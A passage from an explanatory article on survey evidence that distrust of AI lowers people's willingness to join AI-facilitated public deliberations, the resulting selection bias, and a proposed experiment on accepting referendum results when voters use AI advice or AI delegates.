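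The loss of interest depended heavily on people's attitudes to AI. It was 0.30 points for someone with average attitudes, and it grew by 0.13 for each additional point of perceived AI risk. By that estimate, someone who rated the risk two points above average would lose 0.56 points, and someone who rated it two points below would lose only 0.04. People who saw more benefits in AI, or who thought it could develop a personality or a sense of morals, lost less interest. Income and education had no clear effect on willingness to take part, perhaps because saying yes in a survey takes no time or money.

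Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", and it could bias results when people's opinions about AI are related to their opinions on the question. Suppose a town uses an AI-run discussion to decide whether to allow a data centre. Half of its 1,000 residents trust AI, and 70% of them support the project. The other half distrust AI, and 30% of them support it, so the town is evenly split. If 50 residents who trust AI and 30 who distrust it take part, 44 of the 80 participants, or 55%, will support the project. Organisers could reduce this bias by also offering a discussion with human facilitators, or by recruiting more people who distrust AI.

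The experiment measured reactions to a description. People who had used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those of human mediators slightly more often than not, so experience may reduce the penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept this but reply that most people have to decide whether to join before they have used such a system.

### Advice compared with delegated voting

The German respondents rated AI that helps to run a discussion, so their answers don't show how people would react to AI that votes. Verasight's poll suggests that many people are uneasy even about advice from AI. Fewer would probably accept a delegate that votes unsupervised, but people who are uncomfortable using such a tool themselves might still accept the result of a vote in which others used it.

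An experiment could test how the use of AI affects people's acceptance of a referendum result. Researchers would describe the same referendum to everyone and vary at random whether voters had used no AI, had received AI advice, could veto an AI delegate's vote, or had left the decision to the delegate. They would also vary whether the respondent's side won. The answers of respondents told that their side had lost would be the most useful. If they accepted the result almost as readily after AI advice as after an ordinary vote, but much less readily after unsupervised AI voting, a government would have good reason to permit advice but not unsupervised voting. Researchers should also ask respondents whether they would use the tool themselves, since someone might refuse an AI delegate but still accept that her neighbours have one.
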